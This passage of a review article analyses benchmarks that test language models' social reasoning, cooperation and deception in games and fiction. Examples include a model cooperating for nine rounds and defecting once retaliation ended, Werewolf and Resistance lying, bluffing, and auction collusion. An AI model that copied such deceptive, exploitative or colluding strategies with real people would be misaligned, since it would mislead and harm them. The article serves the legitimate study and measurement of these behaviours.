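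At each decision, an agent chooses an action, writes a short explanation and, where the rules allow, sends a message. Each of these has its own score out of 100:

- **Actions.** A program calculates measures such as the cooperation rate and how much the player earned.
- **Stated reasoning.** A model judge rates the explanation for qualities such as planning, interest in the common good and intent to deceive.
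- **Messages.** The judge gives each message one of 15 labels, such as a promise, a threat or misdirection. It also rates how clear and persuasive the message is, and whether it matches what the player did.

A model's explanation may not be the real cause of its action. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this and claim to measure only stated reasoning. A mismatch between explanation and action is still informative, because a player that announces cooperation and then defects has misled its partner, whatever caused the choice.

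They tested 11 models, mostly released in 2025, and recruited 50 people through a crowdsourcing platform. Each person played all 24 games with and without messages. Average scores on the hardest level, with hidden information, show the main pattern:

| Player | Actions | Stated reasoning | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
| GPT-5 pro | 82.2 | 92.0 | 66.8 |
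| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 78.2 | 94.0 | 58.0 |
| People | 80.7 | 77.5 | 84.7 |

GPT-5 pro and the DeepSeek model are "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They explained their decisions well but communicated poorly, a pattern that Xie and colleagues call "overthink-undercommunicate". This pattern would not have shown up in a score based only on actions.

Their claim that people were markedly more consistent across the three measures is harder to accept. People were more consistent than the reasoning models, but their highest and lowest scores in the table are 7.2 points apart, compared with 2.1 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.5 for GPT-5.1. Averages can hide mismatches within individual games, so the claim could still be true, but the table doesn't support it. Another caveat about the human results is that participants earned an hourly wage, so exploiting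 a partner didn't increase their pay.

One recorded game shows why the three measures are useful together. Kimi-K2-Thinking played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with GPT-5.1. Each player earns 3 in a round if both cooperate, but if one defects while the other cooperates, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Kimi cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, when GPT-5.1 could no longer retaliate.

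Kimi's explanations changed before its behaviour did. The judge rated the self-interest in them at 34 in the first three rounds, 63 in rounds four to nine, and 94 in the last. Its messages stayed friendly, but the strength of their commitments fell from 79 to 55 to 22 over the same period. If the game had ended after nine rounds, Kimi's cooperation rate would have been perfect.

### Deception as a warning sign

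Xie and colleagues worry that developers could use a published deception score as a target for training models to deceive better. They therefore report signs of deception as possible risks, as a company would treat flaws found by red-teaming its product before release. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes the overall scores difficult to interpret.

The difficulty is that every agent is told to maximise its own total payoff, yet exploiting another player usually lowers its score. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the action score averages four measures: how often the player cooperates, how often both players cooperate, how rarely the player exploits a cooperator, and how much it earns. A player who defects against a cooperator does badly on the first three, so it scores at most 25 out of 100 despite earning the highest possible payoff. Two players who cooperate each earn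 less but score at least 90.

The public goods score includes contributions, free-riding, responses to other players and the group's welfare, but not the player's own earnings. A model that withholds its tokens, as its instructions encourage it to do, gets a low score. The score may still be a good guide to which models are pleasant partners, but it is an ambiguous measure of ability, because a model could score badly either because it doesn't understand cooperation or because it understood its instructions and acted on them.

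Deception can also raise a model's score. In a simplified form of poker, a player scores best on one measure by betting with the worst card about a third of the time, which is the optimal rate of bluffing. In Werewolf, a wolf gets credit when the wolves win. Both scoring choices are reasonable, because a player who never bluffs is playing poker badly. But the overall score therefore combines games that penalise exploiting others with games that can reward deceiving them.

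### Ranking agents by what they earn

By contrast, *Communicate-Predict-Act* (Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein, 2026) defines social intelligence as the ability to achieve one's objectives among others with partly conflicting interests, and measures it by reward. An agent that successfully exploits others therefore ranks higher.

In each round, agents talk in pairs, privately predict what the others will do, and then act simultaneously. Two to five players take part in one of five games:

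- In **Coalition**, some of the players form a group and agree on how to divide the benefits.
- In **Scheduler**, players with different preferences must settle on one option, and everyone does worst if they fail.
- In **Tragedy of the Commons**, players share a resource that survives only if they show restraint.
- In **Survivor**, players with limited ammunition try to be the last one alive, so they form and betray alliances.
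- In **HUPI**, each player tries to pick the highest number that nobody else picks.

Shoresh and colleagues ran 928 games with eight models and calculated Elo ratings from the results. GPT-5 came first with 1603 and Mistral Small came last with 1420, so GPT-5 would be expected to do better than Mistral Small about 74% of the time. Rankings were fairly stable across games, though Qwen3-235B beat GPT-5 in Scheduler. When the researchers removed communication, the differences between models shrank considerably, which suggests that the ratings reflect more than general skill at working out the best move.

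They also addressed the problem of Player A, who earns more than the others in its game while making everyone poorer. Besides comparing models that played together, they compared models that had separately played the same type of game against identical opponents. In the three-round example above, A earned 42 tokens, but a contributor in its seat would have earned 48, so A would lose this second comparison. If the others had kept contributing, A would have earned 66 and still won. The second comparison therefore penalises exploitation only when the exploiter earns less than it would have by contributing.

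### Which social skills predicted success

Shoresh and colleagues then asked which behaviour in a game predicted who would earn more. They measured theory of mind by how accurately a model predicted the other players' actions, and transparency by how accurately the others predicted its own. A model judge rated influence, meaning how far a conversation changed the other player's reasoning and decision. They also measured planning, learning from earlier rounds, susceptibility to influence, and assertiveness, which here means choosing actions that immediately harm other players.

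Together, these measures predicted which player in a pair would earn more with an accuracy of 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Accuracy rose to 0.82 when the weight given to each measure could vary between games. The models' overall Elo ratings gave an accuracy of only 0.67, so how a model behaved in a particular match predicted the outcome better than which model it was.

Influence and transparency mattered most, followed by learning and assertiveness. Planning and theory of mind mattered least. Shoresh and colleagues suggest that it may be better to talk, influence events and adapt than to overthink. This fits M3-Bench, where the reasoning models communicated poorly, but other explanations are possible. For example, theory of mind could be essential but not separate winners from losers if all eight models predicted their opponents about equally well. The judge also saw a player's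 whole history when it rated learning, so it may have given higher learning scores to players who were visibly succeeding.

A player is transparent on this measure whenever others can predict what it will do, so the importance of transparency doesn't show that honest players do well. A player who takes the maximum from a fishery every round is very predictable. The influence measure doesn't separate honest players from dishonest ones either, since a player could get the top rating for a sound argument about overfishing or for a lie about its own catch. Assertiveness comes closest to measuring harm, and whether it helped or hurt a player depended on the game.

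GPT-5's highest rating, 1686, was in Tragedy of the Commons. This means that GPT-5 tended to earn more than other models would have, but the rating doesn't show whether it persuaded everyone to fish less or took more while the others fished less.

### Could the model have exploited the others?

A model may get a high collaboration score because it prefers to cooperate, because it was told to help its partners, or because it never noticed that it could take advantage of them. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026) tested the effect of telling models to help. Five small models each had a supply of energy, which they used up by generating text and regained by answering exam questions correctly. A model that ran out stopped operating unless another donated some of its energy.

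When told to maximise the group's energy, agents donated to revive others, sometimes sacrificing their own survival. Changing the goal to their own energy made them more self-serving, but mostly in subtle ways, such as the advice they gave one another about what to do next. They rarely sabotaged others in a version that added an easy way to do so. This is mildly reassuring about how inclined the models are to sabotage openly, but it is weak evidence of how well they could do it if they tried. The models were also far smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

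To measure capability as well, researchers could run the same game with three instructions: maximise the group's total, maximise your own, and exploit the other players as much as you can. If a model cooperates under the second instruction but exploits its partners skilfully under the third, it has the ability to do harm, and a different prompt could change its good behaviour. A model that fails under the third may be harmless for now, but the collaboration score alone would not distinguish between the two.

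Another problem is that collusion is a form of collaboration. Suppose four models bid for a painting, and the model that values it most would pay up to 80. In honest bidding, that model wins with a bid of 60 and gains 20. If the others agree to bid nothing, it can win with a bid of 1 and gain 79, which it might share with them later. The bidders' total gain almost quadruples, so a test that used this total to measure teamwork would give collusion a much higher score than honest bidding.

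The seller has lost 59 but isn't one of the players. The auction in M3-Bench partly accounts for this with a measure of collusion that lowers a bidder's score. But a separate measure raises the score when all the members of a cartel keep to their agreement.

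## Building a test from a novel or a script

In a story-based simulation, models act as characters from a novel. These characters may want to save a marriage or hide a debt, while the players in an auction or a public goods game want money or tokens. The characters also share a history that affects how they treat one another.

### From a chapter to a test

In *AgentSense*, Mou, Liang and colleagues (2024) describe step by step how they used GPT-4o to turn film and television scripts into scenes for models to play. The same steps work for a novel.

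In an invented novel, Irene has run a bakery for thirty years and Tom has worked for her for nine. In one chapter she sells him the business for 40,000. She tells him the building is safe, although the landlord has just written to say he won't renew the lease. Six months later Tom has lost everything.

A researcher should first check that at least two people talk in the chapter and that each wants something from the other. Mou and colleagues dropped scenes with fewer than ten lines of dialogue.

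The next step is to extract the characters and write a background, so that a model can play the scene without the rest of the book. The background describes Irene and Tom and includes Irene's offer to sell. It has to stop before the lie so that it doesn't reveal what the model should do.

Then the researcher decides which facts each player gets. Both learn the price and the bakery's takings. Only Irene's instructions mention the landlord's letter, and only Tom's mention that a hotel has offered him a job.

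Each character also needs a goal they can achieve in the conversation. Irene's is to get Tom to agree to buy today, and Tom's is to find out whether the bakery has a secure future. "Retire happily" would be useless, because nobody could tell from the conversation whether Irene had managed it. "Tell Tom the lease is safe" would be too specific, because it would give the model the words to say. Mou and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite or delete goals with faults like these, and six graduate students checked the results.

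Finally, the researcher renames the characters and removes anything else that identifies the book. Mou and colleagues made 245 templates this way and filled each with five different casts, which gave them 1,225 scenarios.

One model now plays Irene and another plays Tom, for up to 15 turns. Suppose Irene remarks that she and the landlord haven't had a cross word in thirty years. This is true, but it suggests that the lease is safe. Tom is reassured and agrees to buy. There are several ways to score the conversation:

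| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Did Irene achieve her goal? | Yes, Tom agreed to buy. |
| Did Tom achieve his goal? | Tom says yes. A judge who knows about the letter says no. |
| Can Tom pick Irene's secret from four options? | No. |
| Did Irene behave as she does in the book? | Mostly. She misled Tom, though without a direct lie. |

Mou and colleagues ask the first three questions. They ask the player, the other players and outside judges whether the player achieved its goals, and the answers can differ a lot. Agents run by Llama-2-7B reported achieving 83% of their goals, but a majority vote of three judge models put the figure at 56%.

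No row of the table measures deception. The second and third rows come close, because they show that Tom left with a false belief about what he was trying to find out. If Irene had told him about the letter, she would probably have failed at her goal, and she would have departed from the book. A developer who looked only at the first and last rows would therefore prefer the model that misled him.

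### Which tests use novels?

Of seven tests built on stories, only two have models act out novels, which is what the label "novel-based simulation" suggests. One is CoSER (Wang and colleagues, 2025), which takes its scenes from 771 books with nearly 18,000 characters, according to *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026). The other is *EvolvingWorld* (Zong, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which starts from a given point in a book and lets the models continue the story.

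*DetectiveQA* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) also uses real novels, but the model only reads the text and answers questions about it. *SOCIALEVAL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses new scripts, which hired screenwriters wrote with interactive videos from sites such as YouTube and BiliBili as reference material. The remaining two tests, from *Deciphering Digital Detectives* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) and *MIRAGE* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025), use scripts for murder-mystery games.

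| Test | Source | What the model does | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSER | Novels | Acts out scenes | 771 books |
| EvolvingWorld | Novels | Continues the story | 57 books, 222 starting points |
| DetectiveQA | Detective novels | Answers questions | 1,200 questions |
| AgentSense | Film and TV scripts | Acts out disguised scenes | 1,225 scenarios |
| SocialEval | New scripts with several endings | Chooses the hero's lines | 153 scripts |
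| Jubensha study | Mystery-game scripts | Plays the game | 1,115 scripts collected, 4 played |
| MIRAGE | Mystery-game scripts | Plays the game | 8 scripts |

DetectiveQA is more like the false-belief questions about Anna's keys than the simulations. The model reads a novel that stops before the solution, then picks one of four answers. The text averages about 118,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model needs to understand motives and lies, but no character responds to it. Claude 3 Opus, the best of ten models from 2024 or earlier, chose the right answer 82% of the time, but its explanations contained only 37% of the detective's reasoning steps.

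### Murder mysteries with an honest murderer

Scripts for mystery games need the least adaptation, because their writers have already divided the facts among the characters and set their goals. In Jubensha, a Chinese party game whose name means "scripted murder", each player reads what their character saw and did, and one of the characters is the murderer. The players question one another, examine clues and vote on who the murderer is. The murderer wins unless they get the most votes.

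Wu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play four of these games with four or five players each. They thought win rates were of limited use because a win doesn't show how much a player has understood, so they also asked the players 720 factual questions and 56 that required inference. One inference question was who made a thumping noise in a ventilation duct. According to Secretary Wen's script, she left Boss Yang's room through the duct at 23:00. Dr Ling's script says she was preparing to go through the same duct at that time to kill Boss Yang. Neither script is enough to answer the question, so a player has to learn the rest from someone else.

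Players with no memory of the conversation answered 30.5% of the questions about other people's scripts. Giving them a memory raised this to 40.2%, and adding two more modules raised it to 49.8%. The first adds relevant details to a player's answer. The second breaks the answer into separate claims, compares them with the character's script and makes the player try again if too few are true.

The second module, which is meant to stop models making things up, seems to have hurt the murderer, who has to make things up. With the memory module alone, the other players answered 38.0% of the questions about the murderer's script. With both modules they answered 51.4%, slightly more than the 49.5% for innocent characters. The murderer apparently gave away as much as everyone else, and the civilians won more often than under any other set-up.

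As Wu and colleagues say, this is an improvement if the aim is to share information. But it also makes the game a poor test of deception, and there is no sign that anyone intended that effect.

Cai and colleagues measure something closer to deception. After each round of conversation in MIRAGE, every player rates how much it trusts and suspects each of the others. A character's trust index is

total trust ÷ (total trust + total suspicion).

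Suppose three players give a character trust ratings of 6, 7 and 5, and suspicion ratings of 3, 4 and 5. The index is 18 ÷ (18 + 12), or 60%. A murderer with this score has deceived people, but players are right to trust an innocent character. The index can therefore indicate deception only when researchers report it separately for murderers, but the main results are averages over whole games.

Another experiment casts doubt on the index even for murderers. Cai and colleagues forced the murderers to confess and compared the trust they received with and without the confession. Trust fell by less than four points for three of the four models that played civilians, and rose by 1.8 points for the fourth, Yi-1.5-9B. Cai and colleagues describe Yi-1.5-9B as the only model that became more suspicious, but their formula implies the opposite. Either way, if civilians trust a murderer almost as much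 after a confession, their trust can't be good evidence that the murderer lied well.

MIRAGE also measures the share of clues that a player investigates. Of the five main models, Qwen-2-7B investigated the smallest share (18.7%, compared with 35.9% for GPT-4o) but scored best on the outcome of the vote. As with Werewolf, the result of the game depends on more than the skill it seems to test.

### Scripts with several endings

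A novel has one ending, so a researcher who compares a model's behaviour with the book treats the author's choice as the right one. Chen and colleagues avoid this by using branching scripts. At each turning point, the model chooses the main character's next line from a short list, and each line leads to a different episode. On average, a script has about 9.5 routes, 1.4 of which end with the main character achieving their goal.

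In a branching version of the bakery story, Irene could show Tom the letter and lower the price, or praise the takings and keep quiet about the building. If she shows him the letter, the next episode might be a negotiation with the landlord. If she keeps quiet, Tom might ask to see the lease.

The outcome score is the percentage of stories in which the model reaches its goal. The process score is based on 2,493 questions about interpersonal abilities, such as recognizing which of several lines would be persuasive in a given situation.

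In Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 answered 77.6% of the ability questions correctly, almost as many as the 20 graduate students who served as a comparison (80.2%). But it achieved its goal in only 47.1% of the stories, while the students managed 61.8%. It could usually recognise a social skill in a single line, but it was worse at choosing a series of lines that achieved its goal.

The main character's goal is to help or work with others in 106 of the scripts, to compete in 27, and to harm someone else's interests in 20. The gap between models and people was widest in the harmful stories. In Chinese, people succeeded in 51.3% of these, while the best model, Claude 3 Opus, succeeded in 29.7%. Chen and colleagues link this gap to a preference for positive behaviour, which the models showed even when it kept them from reaching the goal.

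Twenty scripts are not many for a comparison of 19 models. Chen and colleagues explain that public sources had too few suitable examples of antisocial behaviour, which made these scripts harder and more expensive to write. On average, a script took 12 hours and cost $40.

### When the model remembers the book

If the model playing Tom was trained on the bakery novel, it may refuse to buy because it has already learned how the book ends. A researcher could mistake this for skill at detecting lies.

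A simple check is to withhold the text. Xu and colleagues gave models only the title and author of each detective novel, followed by the question. Models that had learned nothing useful from training should have scored about 25% by guessing. One model scored slightly lower, and the other nine scored between 34% and 45%. Xu and colleagues consider the problem mild, mainly because models usually did much better with the text. GPT-4, for example, rose from 43% to 74%.

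They may be right, but the check can't separate memory of a book from familiarity with the genre. One question asks why a character called Sainsbury Seale disappeared. The options are that she left voluntarily, met an untimely end, eloped or lost her memory. Anyone who has read a few detective novels would guess the untimely end, which is correct. Asking the same questions with a false title and author would help separate the two. A fall in scores would point to memory, but if scores stayed the same, the models would be relying on the genre or the wording of the options.

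Mou and colleagues disguised their scenes to keep models from recognising them. When they asked 11 models to name the original script from the background alone, the models succeeded only 3% to 7% of the time. This is good evidence that models rarely recognise the disguised scenes. Measuring how much the disguise helped would require the same test on the original scenes, since models might not recognise many of those either.

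A second check revealed a different leak. Mou and colleagues asked the models to guess the characters' secrets before any conversation. GPT-4o got 62% right in a sample of 100 four-option questions, far more than the 25% expected by chance. After the conversations, it scored 77% on the full set. So the conversations may have added only about 15 points, and the background gave away much of the rest. Llama-2-7B scored 35% before the conversations and 33% after them.

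Mou and colleagues score a character's ability to keep secrets as 100% minus the other players' success rate at guessing them. If GPT-4o can guess 62% of the secrets in advance, a character who gives nothing away will score only about 38% against it. The score would be more informative if it counted only secrets that the other player couldn't guess beforehand.

Chen and colleagues wrote new scripts, so models could not have seen them at first. But they have put the scripts on GitHub, where later models may learn from them. In *PersonaArena*, Shi, Lian and colleagues (2026) use ordinary people instead of famous characters. They built 1,000 character profiles from blog posts, replaced the private details and had a model devise a scene around each person. The blogs are public too, but a model is much less likely to remember an obscure blogger than a famous character such as Mr Darcy.

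EvolvingWorld makes remembering a book less useful in another way, by having models continue the story rather than reproduce it. Zong and colleagues also tested models on books they had left out of their own training data, to show whether the training carries over to new books. However, a model such as GPT-5.3-Chat may still have been trained on those books.

### When the plot makes the choice

A model can also behave like the character because the test leaves it little choice. The survey *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026) describes the approach in CoSER as "given-circumstance" acting, where a model performs with a preset plot and motivations. If Irene's preset motivation is to keep Tom from finding out about the letter, the researcher who copied it from the book has supplied the deception. Running the scene again without that motivation would show whether the model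 still misleads Tom.

Setting the circumstances in advance makes more sense if the aim is to test acting. In CoSER, the judge is a language model that plays a literary critic and looks for flaws in four areas, including how well the characters match their profiles in the book. Human raters agreed with the judge about which model was best.

Some of the flaws are very basic. In one scene that *ACTOR* (2026) reproduces from a CoSER evaluation, a small Qwen model plays characters who are supposed to discuss the design of a dome. One character, Tommaso, addresses himself by name, and then two characters describe almost the same handshake and never discuss the design. A model that avoids such mistakes will score better, even if it has no particular skill at dealing with people.

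EvolvingWorld leaves more to the models. Before each scene, they decide who takes part and where it happens, and write a motivation for each character. Afterwards, they update the characters' profiles. A character's mood can change quickly, but its personality should change only after evidence has built up over several scenes. A test can run for up to 20 scenes with 50 interactions each.

This seems to produce more coherent characters. When GPT-5.3-Chat ran the stories, it scored 80 out of 100 for how smoothly the characters developed, compared with 31 in an earlier system called BookWorld. Claude-4.6-Opus had the highest overall score for playing characters, at 95, although the main judge was another Claude model. Zong and colleagues also examined other judges and ran a human evaluation. But coherence doesn't show that a character acts freely, because a character whose profile describes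 a ruthless liar will lie in every scene and score well for consistency.

The main restriction in a branching script is the list of options. Chen and colleagues tested its effect by asking five models to write the next line themselves. On average, 67% of the lines in Chinese and 60% in English meant roughly the same as one of the screenwriters' options. When a model's line matched an option, the model chose that option about 80% of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that the multiple-choice format reflects what models would say.

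This is true of most lines, but in at least a third of cases the models gave a response that the script didn't allow for. A screenwriter could easily overlook a line like Irene's remark that she had never had a cross word with the landlord. If the only options are to confess or to lie, the test will miss models that mislead people with true statements.

### A convincing villain

A model that plays Irene as the book describes her will mislead Tom and score well for it on a test of acting. Another model might get the same score for playing a loyal friend. Averaging over many characters gives a score for role-playing in general, which sounds like a positive ability even though part of the score comes from deceiving other characters.

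MIRAGE's measure of script compliance has this problem and may have a second one. It averages a model judge's rating of how well the player performed its role and a program's score for how closely a script reconstructed from the player's behaviour matches the original. A murderer's script includes the murder. If the player hides the crime well, the reconstructed script may leave it out, so the second score could fall as the acting improves. The five main models all scored between 48.1 and 51.3 on script compliance, so the measure hardly distinguishes them.

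A model that scores low as a villain, like one that plays a werewolf badly, may be either unable or unwilling to deceive. Cai and colleagues warn that models with stricter safety standards might refuse sensitive questions and do worse as a result. They say they put considerable effort into getting such models to obscure critical information instead of refusing to answer. This makes the game fairer but hides a difference between models that a safety researcher would want to know about.

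The remedy is to score the other character's beliefs separately from the performance. A researcher could ask Tom, before and after the conversation, how likely it is that the bakery will still be in the building in a year. Suppose he says 60% at first. He might still say 60% afterwards if Irene avoids the subject, but 90% if she misleads him. A simple secret-keeping score would be the same in both cases, because Tom never discovers the letter.

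AgentSense already has most of what this requires, including private facts and questions about them. AgentSense reports that most models were poor at keeping secrets, while GPT-4o was good at both keeping and guessing them. But none of the seven tests has a headline score for deception. Some story-based tests do measure harmful conduct, including MACHIAVELLI and PRISON, which uses scenes from films.

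### Is fiction good evidence about behaviour?

Wu and colleagues at Fudan claim that fiction distils real conduct. Fiction also has a practical advantage, because a researcher can rarely observe a real fraud from both sides, but a novel may describe what the swindler and the victim each know and think. The novel also provides a reason for the fraud and a relationship it can damage, both of which a bluff in Werewolf lacks.

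Mou and colleagues appeal to the sociologist Erving Goffman, who described social life as a kind of theatrical performance. This is weaker support than it may appear, because even if Goffman is right, a scene written to hold an audience's attention may not resemble everyday life.

Shi and colleagues argue, by contrast, that famous characters are often exaggerated or idealised, so a model that plays them well may still be bad at simulating ordinary people. Their blog-based profiles are probably closer to ordinary life. But bloggers also write for an audience, and a model inferred the profiles and invented the scenes.

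Drama is a particular problem when a test involves lies. Novelists and scriptwriters usually let the audience discover a secret, because a secret that never comes out does little for the plot. Xu and colleagues chose detective novels from a school of writing that gives readers the same evidence as the detective. This makes the questions fair, but real liars have no reason to leave enough clues for anyone to catch them, so a model could solve these mysteries well and still miss an ordinary fraud.

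In a branching script, the screenwriter also decides whether an action, such as a lie, succeeds. The graduate students achieved their goals in only 61.8% of the stories in Chinese and 55.2% in English. Some of their failures may reflect poor judgement, but in other cases they may only have disagreed with the screenwriter about how people would react. Letting another model play Tom avoids this problem, although a model may not react as a person would.

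The defence of fiction is convincing for claims about capability. If a model playing Irene can invent a story that fits thirty years of facts about a bakery and holds up under Tom's questions, it has shown a skill it could use elsewhere, whether or not Irene is a typical baker. The defence fails for claims about propensity because the author decided how often the characters would have a reason to lie. Fiction is also poor evidence of how often a lie would work on real people.

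Researchers could measure how much the exaggeration in fiction matters by writing a second set of scenes with similar secrets and goals, based on records of ordinary disputes such as complaints to a consumer ombudsman. If the same models lied best in both sets, the exaggeration would matter less for ranking them.

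## Setting up the players and turning results into ratings

In the bakery scene, one model played Irene and another played Tom, and neither saw the other's instructions. Having a single model write the whole conversation from both sets of instructions would save time, but that model would have information about the landlord's letter while writing Tom's questions, and it would also determine whether Tom believed Irene.

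### One author or separate agents

In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) compared these arrangements in 90 social situations from SOTOPIA, where two characters meet, each with a private goal. In "script" mode, one model was given all the information about both characters and wrote all the dialogue at once. In "agents" mode, each character had its own model, which was given only that character's information. A third mode, "mindreaders", kept the separate agents but gave each one the other's goals and secrets. The models were GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, both long out of date. GPT-4 rated how far the characters achieved their goals.

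The single author scored significantly higher than the separate agents, partly because it could use information the characters didn't have. In one task, two strangers at a party each have a list of friends and try to find one in common. The single author brought up the right name 13% of the way through the conversation on average, compared with 39% for separate agents. The mindreaders scored about as well as the single author on this task, so access to the other character's list probably explains most of the gap.

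In a haggling task, the single author reached a deal in 94% of conversations and the separate agents in only 30%. Here the mindreaders did significantly worse than the single author, so knowledge doesn't fully explain the gap. A model that writes both sides has no reason to hold out for a better price, whereas the separate agents tended to walk away when a deal looked unlikely. Walking away can be good bargaining, so the single author's higher score may partly reflect agreeableness.

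Zhou and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 on conversations in which a single author wrote both sides, and had it play as separate agents again. It now closed 93% of deals but barely improved at finding mutual friends. It had learned to ask about a particular person, but it couldn't see both lists, so it could only guess whom to ask about.

The problem is worse in a test of deception. If one model writes both Irene and Tom, it writes both Irene's lie and Tom's belief in it, so the lie's success is no evidence of skill. Readers can't always tell which method a study used. Zhou and colleagues had to read the code of a well-known 2023 simulation by Joon Sung Park and colleagues to find out how it generated conversations. They found that in the initial version, a single model wrote all the speakers' lines.

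### A tournament of 22 games

When separate agents play the characters, a model's results depend on which agents play the others. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, deals with this by having ten models play one another in 22 games.

| Family | Games | Examples | What players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal-form | 6 | Prisoner's dilemma, rock-paper-scissors | Choose at the same time, mostly without talking |
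| Economic | 4 | Public goods, bargaining | Divide or invest resources |
| Bluffing | 4 | Liar's Dice, Sheriff of Nottingham | Misrepresent private cards, dice or goods |
| Hidden-role | 6 | Werewolf, Resistance, Chameleon | Find or protect a secret minority |
| Social strategy | 2 | Survivor, Dead Last | Form alliances and vote one another out |

The models are GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and seven openly available Gemma and Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Most are small or mid-sized and none is a frontier model of 2026, so the study is more useful as a guide to testing than as a measure of what the best systems can do.

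The tournament has 4,588 games. In a hidden-role game, one model fills every seat on one team and another model fills every seat on the other. Each pair of models also plays with the teams swapped, so every model plays both sides of every hidden-role game. The rules decide every result, so scoring doesn't need a judge.

A model's win rate depends heavily on its opponents. Playing as the werewolves, GPT-5-mini won 89% of its games against the other models but only 37% against villagers that were also GPT-5-mini.

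### From wins to ratings

A rating takes the strength of the opponents into account. In the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, every player has a strength, and the chance that A beats B is

strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B).

If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 1, A should win three games out of four. Researchers don't know the strengths in advance, so they look for the strengths that best fit all the results. A win over a strong opponent raises a player's estimated strength more than a win over a weak one.

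The Elo scale, which Arpad Elo developed for chess, expresses these strengths as ratings. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, then

expected score of A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400)).

Suppose A has a rating of 1,200 and B has 1,000. The exponent is −200 ÷ 400, or −0.5, and 10 to the power of −0.5 is about 0.316. A's expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.316), or about 0.76. A win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5. Ratings of 1,700 and 1,500 would give the same expected score, because only the difference matters.

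Classic Elo systems adjust ratings after every game. He and colleagues fit all the results at once, so the order of the games doesn't matter, and they set the average rating to 1,000. To check whether a single rating can describe a model's results against different opponents, they grouped each model's opponents into stronger, similar and weaker ones. In 21 of 25 cases, the actual win rate was within two percentage points of the prediction.

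However, the ratings ignore the size of a win. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split 10 tokens, and if one rejects the other's split, neither gets anything. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of the offers that gave it less than half and won 56% of its games, while GPT-4o accepted 22% and won 76%. Accepting a poor offer makes sense for a player who wants tokens, but it lowers the player's rating because the opponent gets more.

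This way of scoring is especially awkward for cooperation. He and colleagues leave four games, including public goods, out of the Elo ratings and instead report how often a model earned more than another player at its table. Ties count towards the total but not as wins. In the earlier public goods example, if all four players contributed everything, they would tie and score 0%, while the only player to withhold its tokens would score 100%. He and colleagues state that the figure describes relative results, not joint success, so "cooperation" describes the games and not what the score rewards.

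### Separate ratings for separate roles

In Resistance, the game of which Avalon is a variant, hidden Spies try to get onto missions and sabotage them. He and colleagues give each model one rating for the Resistance side, which is the majority, and another for the Spies:

| Model | Resistance side | Spy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 1296 | 1076 | −220 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 603 | 1050 | +447 |

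GPT-5-mini is rated far above Qwen2.5-3B on the Resistance side but only 26 points above it as a Spy. That lead corresponds to an expected score of 54% under the formula, and it could easily be due to chance because each model played only 27 games as a Spy.

GPT-5-mini is strong on the Resistance side because it keeps Spies off its teams. When it led, 43% of the teams it proposed included a Spy, compared with 79% of teams picked at random. This skill at deduction doesn't help it hide its identity when it plays as a Spy.

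Across all the competitive games, GPT-5-mini has a rating of 1122 and Qwen2.5-3B has 934, but this gap doesn't mean that GPT-5-mini is a much better deceiver. A model's two role ratings differ by more than 100 points in 37 of the 60 combinations of model and hidden-role game.

Frontier models show a similar pattern on Clocktower Radio, a public leaderboard for a game with Good and Evil sides. Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro have nearly equal ratings, 1747 and 1743, but Kimi won 74% of its games as Evil while MiMo won 58%. MiMo did better as Good, winning 88% to Kimi's 76%. Kimi had played only 34 matches and MiMo 26, so luck may explain much of these differences.

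According to Kelly, the two Gemini models at the top of Game Arena's Werewolf leaderboard also led in chess, a game without hidden information or conversation. Their lead in Werewolf may therefore come more from general ability than from skill at lying. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* gives a separate Werewolf rating for each role.

Even a rating from a bluffing game may be a poor measure of bluffing ability. In Sheriff of Nottingham, merchants declare what is in their bags and may offer the Sheriff a bribe not to look. The top two models in SocialGym's tournament placed there by being honest merchants and strict Sheriffs. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model and the lowest-rated overall, came first. It smuggled in only 2% of its bags and, as Sheriff, inspected 84% of the bags that came with a bribe. The runner-up, Gemma3-4B, smuggled in 6%.

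### Comparing models with random players

A model's ratings in its two roles may also differ because of the game's rules. To measure the rules' effect, He and colleagues ran games in which every player moved at random.

In Chameleon, four Citizens know a secret word, and a fifth player, the Chameleon, doesn't. Each player gives a clue, and the Chameleon has to sound as if it knows the word. When everyone plays at random, the Chameleon's side has a 200-point advantage. Qwen3-1.7B's rating was only 52 points higher as the Chameleon than as the Citizens, so relative to that baseline it was 148 points worse as the Chameleon. Resistance is balanced under random play, so the differences in the table above come from the models.

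He and colleagues also had a random player compete against the models. The median model was rated 205 points above the random player in hidden-role games, 99 points above it in economic games and only 10 points above it in normal-form games. The 10-point gap is weak evidence that the models play badly, because no strategy can beat random play by much in a normal-form game such as rock-paper-scissors. But it does show that ratings from normal-form games reveal little about social skill.

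The random player is a limited baseline because its results depend on how it chooses among legal moves and on who the other players are. The tournament also has no human players for comparison.

### What happens when nobody can talk

A high werewolf rating may not mean that a model is good at persuading other players. He et al. replayed 270 Werewolf deals without the discussion phase, and the werewolves' win rate rose from 56% to 73%. It should have fallen if they had been relying on persuasive lies.

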